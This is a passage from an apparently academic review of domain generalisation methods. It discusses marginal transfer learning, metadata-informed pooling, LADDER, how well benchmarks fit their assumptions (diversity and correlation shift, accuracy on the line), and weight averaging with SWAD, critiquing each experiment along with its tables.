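Domain generalisation started with predictors of this kind. In their 2011 and 2021 papers, Blanchard and colleagues predict an example's label from the example itself and an unlabelled sample from the same domain. *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression* (2023) writes such a predictor as $f(\hat P_X,x)$, where $x$ is the example and $\hat P_X$ is the distribution of inputs in the sample. The approach is called "marginal transfer learning" because a distribution of inputs without their labels is a marginal distribution.

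The approach assumes that a domain's inputs contain information about how to label them. If all of one patient's blood cells give unusually high readings, for example, the cut-off for a lymphocyte should perhaps be higher too. To use such information, Blanchard and colleagues multiply two measures of similarity, called kernels:

$$\bar k\big((P,x),(P',x')\big)=k_1(P,P')\,k_2(x,x').$$

The first compares the patients' overall distributions, and the second compares individual cells. If two cells have a similarity of 0.8 and their patients have a similarity of 0.9, the product is 0.72. If the patients' similarity is 0.1, the product falls to 0.08, so the labelled cell has much less influence on the prediction. Setting $k_1$ to 1 for all pairs of patients gives ordinary pooling.

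Blanchard and colleagues prove that their method's error approaches the lowest possible as the number of domains, the data from each and the unlabelled test sample all grow. But pooling the domains may already achieve that error, for example when two annotators label the same tweets differently, because the tweets contain no information about which annotator labelled them. On Blanchard and colleagues' flow cytometry data, the gain over pooling was tiny.

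*Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that earlier work on marginal transfer did not establish when the approach works or how to detect its failures.

### How much can metadata be worth?

Zhu and colleagues address the question of effectiveness for metadata of any kind, including unlabelled examples. They define three error rates, each the lowest that any predictor could achieve with the information it receives:

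- $R_{\text{pool}}$, for a predictor that receives only the input;
- $R_{\text{DI}}$, for a "domain-informed" predictor that also receives the metadata;
- $R_{\text{full}}$, for a predictor that receives the input and the exact identity of the domain.

More information can't raise the lowest achievable error, because a predictor can ignore it, so

$$R_{\text{pool}}\ge R_{\text{DI}}\ge R_{\text{full}}.$$

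The second inequality also assumes that the metadata add nothing about the label once the domain is known.

Theorem 1 estimates the gain from metadata. Let $f_{\text{pool}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{DI}}(x,m)$ be the best predictions without and with metadata $m$. Let the margin $\gamma(x,m)$ be the probability of the most likely label, given the input and metadata, minus that of the second most likely. Then

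$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(x,m)\,\mathbf 1\{f_{\text{pool}}\ne f_{\text{DI}}\}\big]\ \le\ R_{\text{pool}}-R_{\text{DI}}\ \le\ \Pr\big[f_{\text{pool}}\ne f_{\text{DI}}\big].$$

Metadata therefore help only where they change the best prediction, and they help more where the new prediction is confident. With two labels the lower bound is exact, because switching from the less likely label to the more likely one reduces the error by exactly the margin.

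Theorem 2 gives a simpler guarantee for problems with posterior drift. If the margin is always at least $\gamma$, and two random draws of metadata for the same input lead to different best predictions with probability at least $\epsilon$, then the gain is at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$.

Suppose the more likely label depends on the domain for 40 per cent of inputs. For each of these inputs, one of the two labels has a probability of 90 per cent in half the domains and 10 per cent in the other half. For each remaining input, the more likely label is the same in every domain and has a probability of 90 per cent. The table shows the lowest achievable error rates.

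| Information available | Disputed inputs (40%) | Other inputs (60%) | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 50% | 10% | 26% |
| Input and metadata that indicate the right side 75% of the time | 30% | 10% | 18% |
| Input and metadata that always indicate the right side | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With perfect metadata, $\gamma$ is 0.8 and $\epsilon$ is half of 0.4, or 0.2. The true gain is 16 points, and Theorem 2 guarantees 8. The guarantee is half the true gain because the proof assumes the least favourable relation between how often two random domains disagree with each other and how often a random domain disagrees with pooling. If 95 per cent of domains were on one side, two random domains would disagree 9.5 per cent of the time and pooling would disagree with 5 per cent of domains, so halving the first figure would give a good estimate of the second. With an even split, both figures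 are 50 per cent, so halving is too cautious.

The gain is 8 points with the less reliable metadata, and only exact knowledge of the domain could provide the other 8. Theorem 3 bounds this gap in the same way as Theorem 1. Blanchard and colleagues had shown when the gap is zero but had not measured its size.

All three theorems concern the best possible predictors, not what a method learns from limited data. Zhu and colleagues propose domain-informed ERM, which minimises the average training loss of a model that takes both $x$ and $m$ as inputs. The model must learn what the metadata mean from the training domains, and three domains provide at most three different values. The kind of metadata also matters. A hospital's name would identify the labelling convention of any training hospital, but it would be useless for a new one.

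### When metadata cannot help

If one function of the input makes the best prediction in every domain, metadata about the test domain can't lower the best achievable error. Zhu and colleagues call such a function a universal Bayes classifier. One exists under covariate shift, and also when label probabilities differ between domains but the most likely label for each input stays the same.

Even then, metadata can help if the class of models is too limited. Suppose one scanner gives readings from 0 to 2, with anything above 1 indicating disease, and another gives readings from 4 to 6, with a cut-off of 5. The two ranges don't overlap, so a flexible enough function of the reading can classify every scan correctly, but a model with a single cut-off can't. If 60 per cent of scans come from the first scanner, the best single cut-off is 1, which misclassifies half of the second scanner's readings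 and gives an overall error of 20 per cent. Letting the cut-off depend on the scanner reduces the error to zero, but so would using a more flexible pooled model without metadata.

### From 49 to 90 per cent

The most striking experiment by Zhu and colleagues uses the sentiment data, in which each annotator is a domain. The model predicts how positive a particular annotator found a sentence, on a five-point scale. The metadata are a twelve-entry profile of the annotator, including age, race, education, politics and gender. Zhu and colleagues put the profile and the sentence into one text prompt and fine-tuned BERT, an early language model. Accuracy was 49.1 per cent with pooling and 90.5 per cent with domain-informed ERM. IRM, group DRO and CORAL, which do not use the profile at prediction time, scored between 48.1 and 49.1 per cent.

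Sentences shared between the training and test sets are an unlikely explanation, since the training sentences are tweets and the test sentences come from blog posts. Shared annotators are a more serious concern. The training set has 59,235 labelled examples from 1,481 annotators, and the test set has 1,419 from 878 annotators. Neither the main text nor the appendix specifies whether the test annotators also labelled training data.

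All the test annotators in Zhu and colleagues' experiment had probably labelled training data too. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had already used the same collection in *You Are What You Annotate*, and Deng is a co-author of both papers. Their version has about 59,000 training examples, 1,400 test examples and 1,481 annotators in total, and the same annotators appear in training and testing. The matching sizes suggest that Zhu and colleagues used this version. If so, their experiment measures how well a model predicts new labels from familiar annotators, which may be useful for personalisation but isn't domain generalisation.

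A profile with twelve entries may also identify an annotator almost uniquely. If each entry had only three possible values, there would be over 530,000 possible profiles for 1,481 people. Knowing who the annotator is helps a great deal in these data. Deng and colleagues found that always predicting the annotator's most frequent label, without using the sentence, was right 49.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.1 per cent for BERT when it was given only the sentence.

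Familiarity with the annotators doesn't fully explain Zhu and colleagues' accuracy of 90.5 per cent. Deng and colleagues trained one vector for each annotator and another based on the labels the annotator had given. For a familiar annotator, these vectors could in principle hold whatever is useful in the profile, but with both, BERT reached only 64.6 per cent and a larger model 69.8. Zhu and colleagues trained for ten passes over the data instead of three, and at a higher learning rate, which may explain some of the difference.

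When Deng and colleagues trained on 70 per cent of the annotators and tested on the rest, the vectors lowered accuracy from 43.9 per cent to between 37.0 and 40.8. A large gain on familiar annotators can therefore disappear on new ones. This isn't a direct test of profiles, because a new annotator's profile, unlike an untrained vector, contains information.

In another version, Zhu and colleagues froze the language models and trained only a small classifier on their outputs. Adding the profile improved accuracy by less than one point for a linear classifier but by 23 to 30 points for a small neural network. A linear classifier can use the profile only to shift each label's score, and that shift is the same for every sentence. Broad tendencies, such as one age group giving more positive ratings, therefore seem to add little. The neural network may have learned how particular groups read particular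 sentences, or it may have memorised individual annotators. Testing on annotators who contributed no training labels would help distinguish these explanations. Without such a test, the 41-point gain is weak evidence about unseen domains.

### Reviewers and image styles

The experiment on Amazon reviews is a better test, because none of the 1,334 test reviewers appear in the training data. The model predicts a review's star rating, and the metadata are 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. Zhu and colleagues found that the extra reviews raised average accuracy from 72.2 to 73.4 per cent, and accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile from 55.1 to 56.4 per cent.

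With only three runs per method, neither difference is statistically significant. But the extra reviews also raised average accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points in all four comparisons that used frozen language models. A gain of about one point is therefore plausible, though all the comparisons use the same reviewers.

The theory predicts little gain on PACS, because what counts as a giraffe hardly varies between styles. The metadata, short descriptions such as "a pencil sketch", left pooling's accuracy unchanged at 98.6 per cent with the large CLIP model. With a small version of DINOv2, another pretrained image model, they raised it from 87.6 to 89.0 per cent.

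Zhu and colleagues conclude that the benefit fades as models grow, which we would expect if metadata only make up for a limited model class. This is mostly right, but the medium-sized DINOv3 model gained more than the small one (2.7 points against 1.6). All of the medium-sized model's gain came from photos, on which its accuracy rose from 79.6 to 90.8 per cent. The model had seen only three other descriptions in training, so other styles may not show the same gain.

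### Unlabelled examples as context

*Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* compares marginal transfer with in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Those examples usually have labels, unlike the ones in marginal transfer. In *Context is Environment* (2024), Gupta and colleagues combine the two by supplying unlabelled test examples as context. The Amazon experiment uses a reviewer's other reviews in a similar way. The researcher then doesn't have to decide which facts about a domain matter, but the model still has to learn from the training domains how to use the context.

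Unlabelled data often don't help. In a large 2022 study of ten datasets, cited by Zhu and colleagues, Sagawa and colleagues found that methods using unlabelled data frequently failed to improve on strong ERM baselines. One possible reason, based on the theory, is that unlabelled examples help only if they reveal a difference that changes the best prediction.

### LADDER

A model can also use unlabelled test data to decide which training domains to rely on. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, propose a method that works as follows:

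1. Train one network to extract features that predict the label, and another to extract "style" features that distinguish the domains.
2. Freeze both networks and train a separate classifier for each training domain.
3. Record the distribution of style features in each training domain.
4. Given unlabelled examples from a test domain, find the $K$ training domains with the most similar style distributions.
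5. Average the scores of their classifiers, with weights proportional to $e^{-d/\tau}$, where $d$ is the distance between the distributions and $\tau$ sets how quickly the weight falls.

For example, if two training domains are at distances 1 and 2 and $\tau$ is 1, the nearer one gets a weight of 73 per cent and the other gets 27 per cent.

LADDER relies on the assumption that domains with similar styles have similar labelling rules. Two hospitals with identical scanners and different diagnostic conventions would violate it. The method also needs training domains close to the test domain. With unlimited data from each of $n$ training domains, and correctly extracted features, the bound on excess risk is proportional to

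$$\left(\frac Kn\right)^{2/d_M},$$

where $d_M$ is the number of dimensions in which the style distributions vary. If $d_M$ is 2, halving the bound takes twice as many domains, but if $d_M$ is 10 it takes 32 times as many.

Jiang and colleagues tested LADDER on satellite images (FMoW) and camera-trap photos (iWildCam). Two versions of LADDER in the table use no information about the test domain beyond the image itself. ARM-CML, an earlier method, averages learned features of the unlabelled test images and gives the average to the classifier. Macro F1 weights rare and common species equally.

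| Method | Sees other test images? | FMoW accuracy | iWildCam accuracy | iWildCam macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 46.7% | 42.3% | 11.2 |
| LADDER, equal weights | No | 49.7% | 44.4% | 4.5 |
| LADDER, weights from each image | No | 50.0% | 58.0% | 14.4 |
| ARM-CML | Yes | 47.9% | 54.1% | 14.7 |
| LADDER, full method | Yes | 50.2% | 61.7% | 11.6 |

LADDER gets most of its lead over ERM without using other test images. On FMoW, the version that sets the weights from each image separately is within 0.2 points of the full method, which is not a statistically significant difference. On iWildCam, the same version accounts for about 16 points of the 19-point lead. This version is a single function of the image, so its lead over ERM must come from the model class and the training procedure.

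Using the other test images raises accuracy on iWildCam by 3.7 points, or about 2.4 standard errors. But it lowers macro F1 by 2.8, which suggests that the full method does better on common species and worse on rare ones.

The ARM-CML results are better evidence that unlabelled examples can help. ARM-CML beat ERM on all three measures, and Jiang and colleagues had no obvious reason to favour it, since it competes with their own method. But their iWildCam baseline is weak. ERM's macro F1 was 11.2 when they trained on 64 camera locations, compared with 31.0 in WILDS with over 200 camera traps. A stronger baseline might leave less room for improvement.

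### Is this still domain generalisation?

Researchers disagree about whether methods that use information about the test domain count as domain generalisation. Zhu and colleagues quote two surveys that define the goal as learning a function of the input alone, which would exclude marginal transfer, the field's founding method. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* places marginal transfer between domain generalisation and domain adaptation.

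It is more useful to distinguish methods by whether they have to train again for each new domain. Domain adaptation typically trains a separate model for each test domain. Domain-informed ERM and LADDER fix all their parameters beforehand and use the same model on any new domain without labels from it, so they still count as domain generalisation.

A fair comparison must still state what information each method receives, because that information isn't always available. A camera trap can collect thousands of images before anyone needs a prediction, but a clinic sending its first scan has no others to provide. In the iWildCam experiment, Jiang and colleagues also used location labels to group the test images by camera.

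Domain-informed ERM pools the training data and uses the same objective as ordinary pooling, so when it does better, the gain comes from the extra information in its input.

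## Do the benchmark datasets meet the assumptions?

Each theorem about pooling, and each method that tries to improve on it, assumes something about how domains differ. A tie between methods on PACS is therefore little evidence of how they would compare on hospital data, unless hospitals differ from one another in much the same way as image styles do. Researchers have measured how the domains in several benchmarks differ, and the results fit some of the assumptions much better than others.

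### Are the domains random draws?

The two-level model treats training and test domains as independent draws from one source. PACS fits this assumption poorly because its creators deliberately chose photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and nobody has defined a population of image styles from which those four could be a random sample. Most studies train on all domains but one and test on the one left out. *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a compromise due to the limited number of domains.

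The assumption is more plausible for the 200 or so camera traps in iWildCam or the thousands of reviewers in the Amazon data. Randomly assigning cameras to training and testing would make the two groups comparable, even if the cameras are not a random sample of all cameras. Camelyon17 has real hospitals, but very few. As *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) notes, the model is trained on three hospitals and tested on a fourth.

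Even when domains are drawn at random, a benchmark with four domains often tests extrapolation, while one with 200 cameras rarely does. Suppose we rank domains by some property, such as how dark the images are. With three training domains, the test domain has a 1 in 4 chance of being the darkest. With 200, the chance is 1 in 201.

Colored MNIST departs furthest from random draws. Colour agrees with the label 90, 80 and 10 per cent of the time in its three domains, so when the third is the test domain, no training domain resembles it. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) added a fourth domain. When colour agreed with the label 70 per cent of the time in the new domain, the baseline methods still did far worse on their worst domain than on their median one. The gap was much smaller when colour mostly disagreed with the label in the new domain. Much of the failure on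 Colored MNIST is therefore due to the lack of any training domain that resembles the test domain.

However, non-random domains can't explain why ERM does well elsewhere. In WILDS, ERM outperformed the other methods when the domains were reviewers and when they were 40,000 molecular scaffolds. The assumption of random draws is far more plausible for these domains than for those in PACS.

### New inputs and changed correlations

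*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways a test domain can differ from the training data. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two, such as pencil lines. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but go with different labels, such as grass that appears with horses in one domain and with cars in the other.

Let $p$ and $q$ be the distributions of the non-causal features $z$ in the training and test data. Let $\mathcal S$ be the set of features that occur in only one of them and $\mathcal T$ the set that occur in both. The two measures are

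$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\ \sum_y\big|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\big|\,dz.$$

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose red and green are equally common, and colour matches the label 90 per cent of the time in training and 10 per cent in testing. Testing introduces no new colour, so the diversity shift is zero, and the correlation shift is 0.8.

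To estimate these quantities, Ye and colleagues train a network to predict which domain an image comes from, given its label. They then estimate how its internal features are distributed in each domain and put the results into the formulas. For the colour example they obtained 0.67, so the method detects the shift but underestimates it somewhat. The table gives their estimates for several datasets. The last column is one minus the diversity shift.

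| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift | Most correlation shift possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Office-Home | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| NICO (animals and vehicles) | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

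Most datasets have almost entirely one kind of shift. ImageNet-V2 is surprising because it was collected to resemble ImageNet, a large photo collection, and people can hardly tell the two apart.

The zeros for PACS and Terra Incognita are weak evidence that these datasets lack correlation shift. Correlation shift counts only features that occur in both domains, and the definitions imply that correlation shift and diversity shift can't add up to more than 1. A dataset with a diversity shift of 0.92 could therefore score at most 0.08 for correlation shift, even if every shared feature's relation to the label were reversed. The estimation method also makes low values more likely, because a network that can tell a sketch from a photo by the pencil lines alone is unlikely to learn about backgrounds whose relation to the label has changed. The zero for Office-Home is better evidence, since a much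 higher value was possible. For Camelyon17, the estimated diversity shift is 1.07, which is above the theoretical maximum, and the standard error is 0.80, so the estimate is of little use.

These measurements are evidence against two of the assumptions that Gouk and colleagues used to get stronger guarantees. The density ratio can't stay below any limit $\rho$ if some inputs occur in only one domain, and the distance $\sigma$ between domains could be close to 1, because a flexible network could label photos correctly and sketches wrongly. Of their theorems, only the general one for covariate shift is left for PACS, and its guarantee is by far the weakest when there are only three training domains.

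### Do methods rank differently on the two kinds of shift?

Ye and colleagues also compared ERM with 15 other methods, using DomainBed's code and search procedure but mostly the smaller ResNet-18. The table shows accuracies for ERM and six rivals. The new-input column is the average over PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17. In the other three datasets, it is mainly the correlations that change. SagNet trains a network to ignore image style.

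| Method | New inputs (average) | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.5% | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
| RSC | 71.1% | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% |
| SagNet | 70.4% | 30.5% | 85.8% | 69.8% |
| MMD | 69.7% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% |
| VREx | 70.0% | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% |
| Group DRO | 68.9% | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% |
| IRM | 70.3% | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% |

Ye and colleagues give each method a point for every dataset on which it is above ERM's standard error bar and subtract a point for every dataset on which it is below. RSC, MMD and SagNet have positive scores on new inputs and negative scores on changed correlations. VREx and group DRO show the opposite pattern, and no method has a positive score on both. They sensibly conclude that researchers should test on both kinds of data.

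The rankings are fragile. ERM's error bar on PACS is 0.0 after rounding, so SagNet gets a point for scoring 81.6 per cent against ERM's 81.5. MMD shares the top score on new inputs even though its average is 0.8 points below ERM's, because its 4.3-point loss on Terra Incognita lowers its score no more than a tiny loss would. VREx and group DRO have positive scores on changed correlations only because of Colored MNIST.

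NICO is a more realistic test of whether specialised methods can cope with a reversal. Ye and colleagues arranged the photographs so that context helps to identify the class in training but is misleading in testing. On snow, for example, the first training domain has 400 vehicles and 10 animals, while the test domain has 10 vehicles and 90 animals. A model that relied on context alone would be right only 10 per cent of the time, but ERM was right 72 per cent of the time. RSC beat ERM by 2.2 points, which is less than the standard error of the difference, about 2.5.

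The large gains on Colored MNIST also depended on labels from the test domain, which Ye and colleagues used to select models for that dataset and for CelebA. In CelebA the task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature. Group DRO might have done better there with gender labels, because the DomainBed version reweights whole domains without using them.

### Is the labelling rule the same everywhere?

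We can't use OoD-Bench to check whether domains share a labelling rule, because Ye and colleagues assume from the start that they do. This assumption, called covariate shift, is also hard to test on PACS. Identical images with different labels in two domains would contradict it, but no image is both a photo and a sketch, so no such pair can exist across those domains.

A more useful question is whether one classifier can label two domains well. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) trained about 12,000 networks with ERM on PACS, VLCS and Rotated MNIST. They then searched for a single classifier on each network's internal features that had a low error on both the training data and the test domain. They usually found one, so a shared rule seems to exist in these datasets. The evidence isn't conclusive,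 because a classifier that can recognise an image's style from the features might apply a different rule to each style.

Tables of records allow a more direct check, because two people with the same recorded details can appear in different domains. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) made this check in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, which introduced the WhyShift testbed. They found that the most common kind of shift in their tabular data was a change in the label probabilities for the same recorded details. Missing variables are a likely cause. For example, if a model predicts income from age, education and occupation, people with the same values can have different incomes in two states because local wages differ and aren't recorded.

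The covariate-shift assumption is therefore a poor fit for much tabular data, including some medical and financial records. But a change in label probabilities doesn't guarantee that another method can beat ERM. The best prediction may stay the same, and even when it changes, the change may be impossible to detect from the old domains alone.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues (2021) found a strong positive correlation between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on a shifted one across a wide range of models. They found it on variants of two standard photo collections, an artificial task of estimating an object's pose, the satellite images of FMoW and the wildlife photographs of iWildCam. If models relied on harmful spurious features, we might instead expect those with the highest accuracy on familiar data to do worse on new domains.

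This pattern favours ERM. If anything that improves accuracy on familiar data also improves it on new data, the best plan is to train the most accurate network possible, and validation on the training domains is a good way to choose it. Baek, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that the pattern helps with selecting a model, but we can't use it to tell how accurate the model will be on the new data unless some of those data have labels.

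Teney and colleagues reported exceptions in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), where in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy moved in opposite directions on some real datasets. They argued that earlier studies could have missed such cases by comparing too narrow a range of models.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a dataset on which the two accuracies rise together can't be used to test whether a method has removed harmful spurious features, because the shift in that dataset doesn't make spurious features harmful. They audited leading datasets and found that most show this pattern. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the audit covered image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS,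 and the researchers also found that spurious correlations are a concern in CivilComments, a dataset of online comments.

*ODP-Bench* (2025), a different kind of study, also fits this account of PACS. It tests algorithms that try to predict how well a model will do on new, unlabelled data. These algorithms fail on datasets with strong spurious correlations, but for each of the seven kinds of object in PACS, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was between 0.64 and 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

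### When can a benchmark reward a robust method?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call a benchmark well specified if its shift reveals which models rely on spurious features. In such a benchmark, a model that uses every correlation in the training data does worse on the test domain than one that uses only the stable correlations. A small change in the spurious correlation may not be enough to cause this difference.

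An invented example shows how large the change must be. A classifier has two scores for each picture, one for the animal's shape and one for the amount of grass. In training, each score averages $+1$ for a horse and $-1$ otherwise, with independent noise of variance 1. Pooling gives the two scores equal weight. In the test domain, shape is unchanged and the average grass score is $s$ times what it was in training. Pooling's accuracy is then

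$$\Phi\left(\frac{1+s}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, while a classifier that uses shape alone has an accuracy of $\Phi(1)$.

| Grass as a clue in the test domain | Pooling | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| As strong as in training ($s=1$) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Half as strong ($s=0.5$) | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| Useless ($s=0$) | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| Fully reversed ($s=-1$) | 50.0% | 84.1% |

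The two are equal when grass keeps 41 per cent of its strength. On a benchmark where it keeps more, a method that correctly identifies grass as unstable and ignores it will do worse than ERM. That result is hardly evidence of a flaw in the method, but a user whose future domains resemble the benchmark would still be better off with ERM.

### Can a harmful feature hide behind a line?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues say that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold. Whether a line shows that a benchmark is badly specified depends on how the compared models differ. In the horse example, suppose a better network measures shape twice as well, so that its shape score averages $\pm2$, and gives shape twice the weight of grass. Its accuracy is 98.7 per cent in training and 91.0 per cent when grass is fully reversed, compared with 92.1 and 50.0 per cent for the original network.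 Ignoring grass would still raise the better network's accuracy in the reversed domain from 91.0 to 97.7 per cent, so this benchmark could reward a robust method even though training and reversed-domain accuracy rise together.

The pattern can also come from averaging over a mixed test set. Suppose that, as models improve, accuracy falls from 80 to 75 per cent on one half of the test images and rises from 60 to 80 per cent on the other half. Overall accuracy rises from 70 to 77.5 per cent, which hides the decline. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for such subsets with a method called OODSelect. They found coherent groups of examples, sometimes more than half of the test set, on which models with higher accuracy in training had lower accuracy in testing.

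A search like this will find some subsets by chance, because any large test set contains images that good models happen to get wrong. A convincing subset should show the same decline in models that were not used in the search. If the subsets pass this test, accuracy on the line is weaker evidence that spurious features are harmless than it first appeared, and the earlier audit may have dismissed whole datasets too quickly for showing it.

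### Do the theories' quantities predict accuracy?

The 12,000 networks of Vedantam and colleagues also test a classical theory of domain adaptation, due to Ben-David and colleagues. It bounds a model's error on the test domain $T$ in terms of its error on the training data $S$:

$$L_T(f)\le L_S(f)+d(S,T)+\lambda.$$

The distance $d$ is large when a classifier can easily tell the two sets of inputs apart. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of errors on $S$ and $T$ that any single classifier can achieve.

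For each choice of dataset and training domains, Vedantam and colleagues trained 100 networks with random hyperparameters. They then measured how well each part of the bound ranked the networks by test error, using a rank correlation where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

| Quantity | Rank correlation with test error |
|---|---|
| Training-domain validation error alone | 0.71 |
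| Validation error plus distance | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Validation error plus distance plus $\lambda$ | 0.22 to 0.51 |
| Uncertainty of predictions on unlabelled test images | 0.73 |

The ranges cover three ways of measuring distance. Adding the distance to validation error makes it a much worse predictor. Adding $\lambda$ as well, which requires test labels, only partly offsets this. The bounds are also loose, mainly because the distance is large.

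A network can do well on a distant domain. For example, one domain might be two clouds of points on the left of a page, with horses above dogs, and another might have the same arrangement on the right. A vertical line separates the domains perfectly, so the distance between them is large, but a horizontal line that separates horses from dogs on the left works just as well on the right. A classifier can therefore transfer even when the features look different across domains. Vedantam and colleagues conclude that a small distance seems neither necessary nor sufficient for good accuracy on a new domain, which may be one reason why methods that force features to match have gained so little.

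Validation error was the better predictor on PACS and VLCS, while uncertainty on the test images was better on Rotated MNIST. Networks with the same validation error could still differ considerably on new domains. Vedantam and colleagues also tried a norm of the network's weights, a type of measure used to bound complexity. It had a rank correlation of 0.39 by itself and added nothing useful when combined with validation error. This is another reason to be cautious about Gouk and colleagues' advice to regularise heavily, though it isn't a direct test of that advice, since the norm is only a proxy for Rademacher complexity.

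Another proposed measure is sharpness, which is how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Its rank correlation with test error was only 0.12 in these experiments. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) found that many sharpness measures were informative about the drop in accuracy on corrupted or slightly altered versions of small photographs. The outcome was test error in the first study and the gap between training and test accuracy in the second, but a measure that works for blurred photos evidently need not work for a new style or camera.

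This means that nobody can explain ERM's score on PACS by a measured distance between its domains. None of it refutes the minimax theorems, which don't predict which of 100 networks will do best on sketches.

### Unfair tests or ordinary shifts?

The evidence may mean that the benchmarks are unfair to specialised methods, because they rarely contain the reversals those methods are designed to handle. Alternatively, such reversals may be rare in practice, and the benchmarks may reflect this.

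*Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) provides the best support for the second reading. Across a range of tabular tasks, predictors that used all available features were more accurate on new domains than predictors that used only causes of the outcome. The horse example suggests a reason, since a non-causal feature that loses half its strength in a new domain is unstable but still worth using. The finding concerns records with named columns, from which a person can pick the likely causes, and it may not carry over to images.

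A medical example supports the first reading. Stanford HAI describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays, many of which showed a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube as treatment after the diagnosis, so a model that relies on it could miss the patients who most need one. Holding out a hospital would probably not expose the problem, because treated patients have chest tubes at every hospital. The harmful shift is from archived X-rays to X-rays of patients not yet diagnosed, and a benchmark that treats each hospital as a domain does not include that shift.

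*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers an explanation that partly reconciles the two readings. It argues that specialised methods should do well when the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly, as in Colored MNIST or CelebA, but that the subtler and more complicated shifts in DomainBed can weaken the conditions these methods need. On this view, some harmful features in DomainBed may be real but too hard to isolate. Even on the paper's version of Colored MNIST, IRM's advantage over ERM shrinks with more data. With 500 training examples, IRM scored 72.0 per cent and ERM 69.0, while a model trained on greyscale images scored 82.0. With 2,000 examples, the scores were 91.0, 90.0 and 93.0 respectively.

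Specialised methods don't always do well on benchmarks that contain a reversal, which weakens the case that the benchmarks are unfair. They do well on Colored MNIST, at least with help from test labels, but none clearly beats ERM on NICO, which has an equally deliberate reversal and uses real photographs. So the tie with ERM on PACS and similar datasets is probably due partly to the lack of reversals and partly to the weakness of the methods.

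Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend that researchers prioritise datasets without accuracy on the line and avoid averaging results over datasets of different kinds. This would test robust methods properly, but it would not show how often users need them, because datasets chosen for their harmful shifts can't show how common such shifts are. Their suggestion to build datasets around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, is more promising for this purpose, since nobody would have arranged the shift to make ERM fail.

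## What has raised scores above plain pooling, and does it count against the claim?

While methods that use domain labels were tying with ERM, other changes raised scores on the same benchmarks by several points. In the 2021 version of DomainBed, ERM averaged 63.3 per cent on the five datasets without digit images. By 2023 an improved form of pooling had reached 68.9 per cent with the same network architecture.

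Gains over plain pooling would count against the claim that ERM is hard to beat if they came from a training objective that made better use of the domain labels. Gains from a better way of minimising the pooled loss would show only that the earlier baseline was weaker than it could have been.

### Averaging the weights along one run

Training updates a network's weights thousands of times, and DomainBed keeps the weights from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) instead averages the weights from many updates. It starts averaging when the loss on held-out data from the training domains stops falling, includes the weights after every update, and stops once that loss has clearly risen. The result is a single network of the usual size, so predictions take no longer.

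SWAD averages 66.9 per cent on the five datasets, 2.7 points above the 64.2 per cent that Cha and colleagues got when they ran ERM themselves. They report a gain of 3.6 points because they compare SWAD with DomainBed's published ERM score. But they trained on DomainNet for three times as many steps as DomainBed did, which helps ERM too.

SWAD still minimises the pooled loss. It uses domain labels only to put 32 images from each training domain into every batch, which gives the domains equal weight.

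Adding CORAL's penalty to SWAD raises the average to 67.3 per cent. Most of the gain comes from Office-Home (0.7 points) and Terra Incognita (1.0 point), each about three standard errors. Office-Home is also where CORAL had its most convincing lead in DomainBed. The domain labels therefore seem to help a little on these images, beyond what weight averaging provides.

### Why averaging helps

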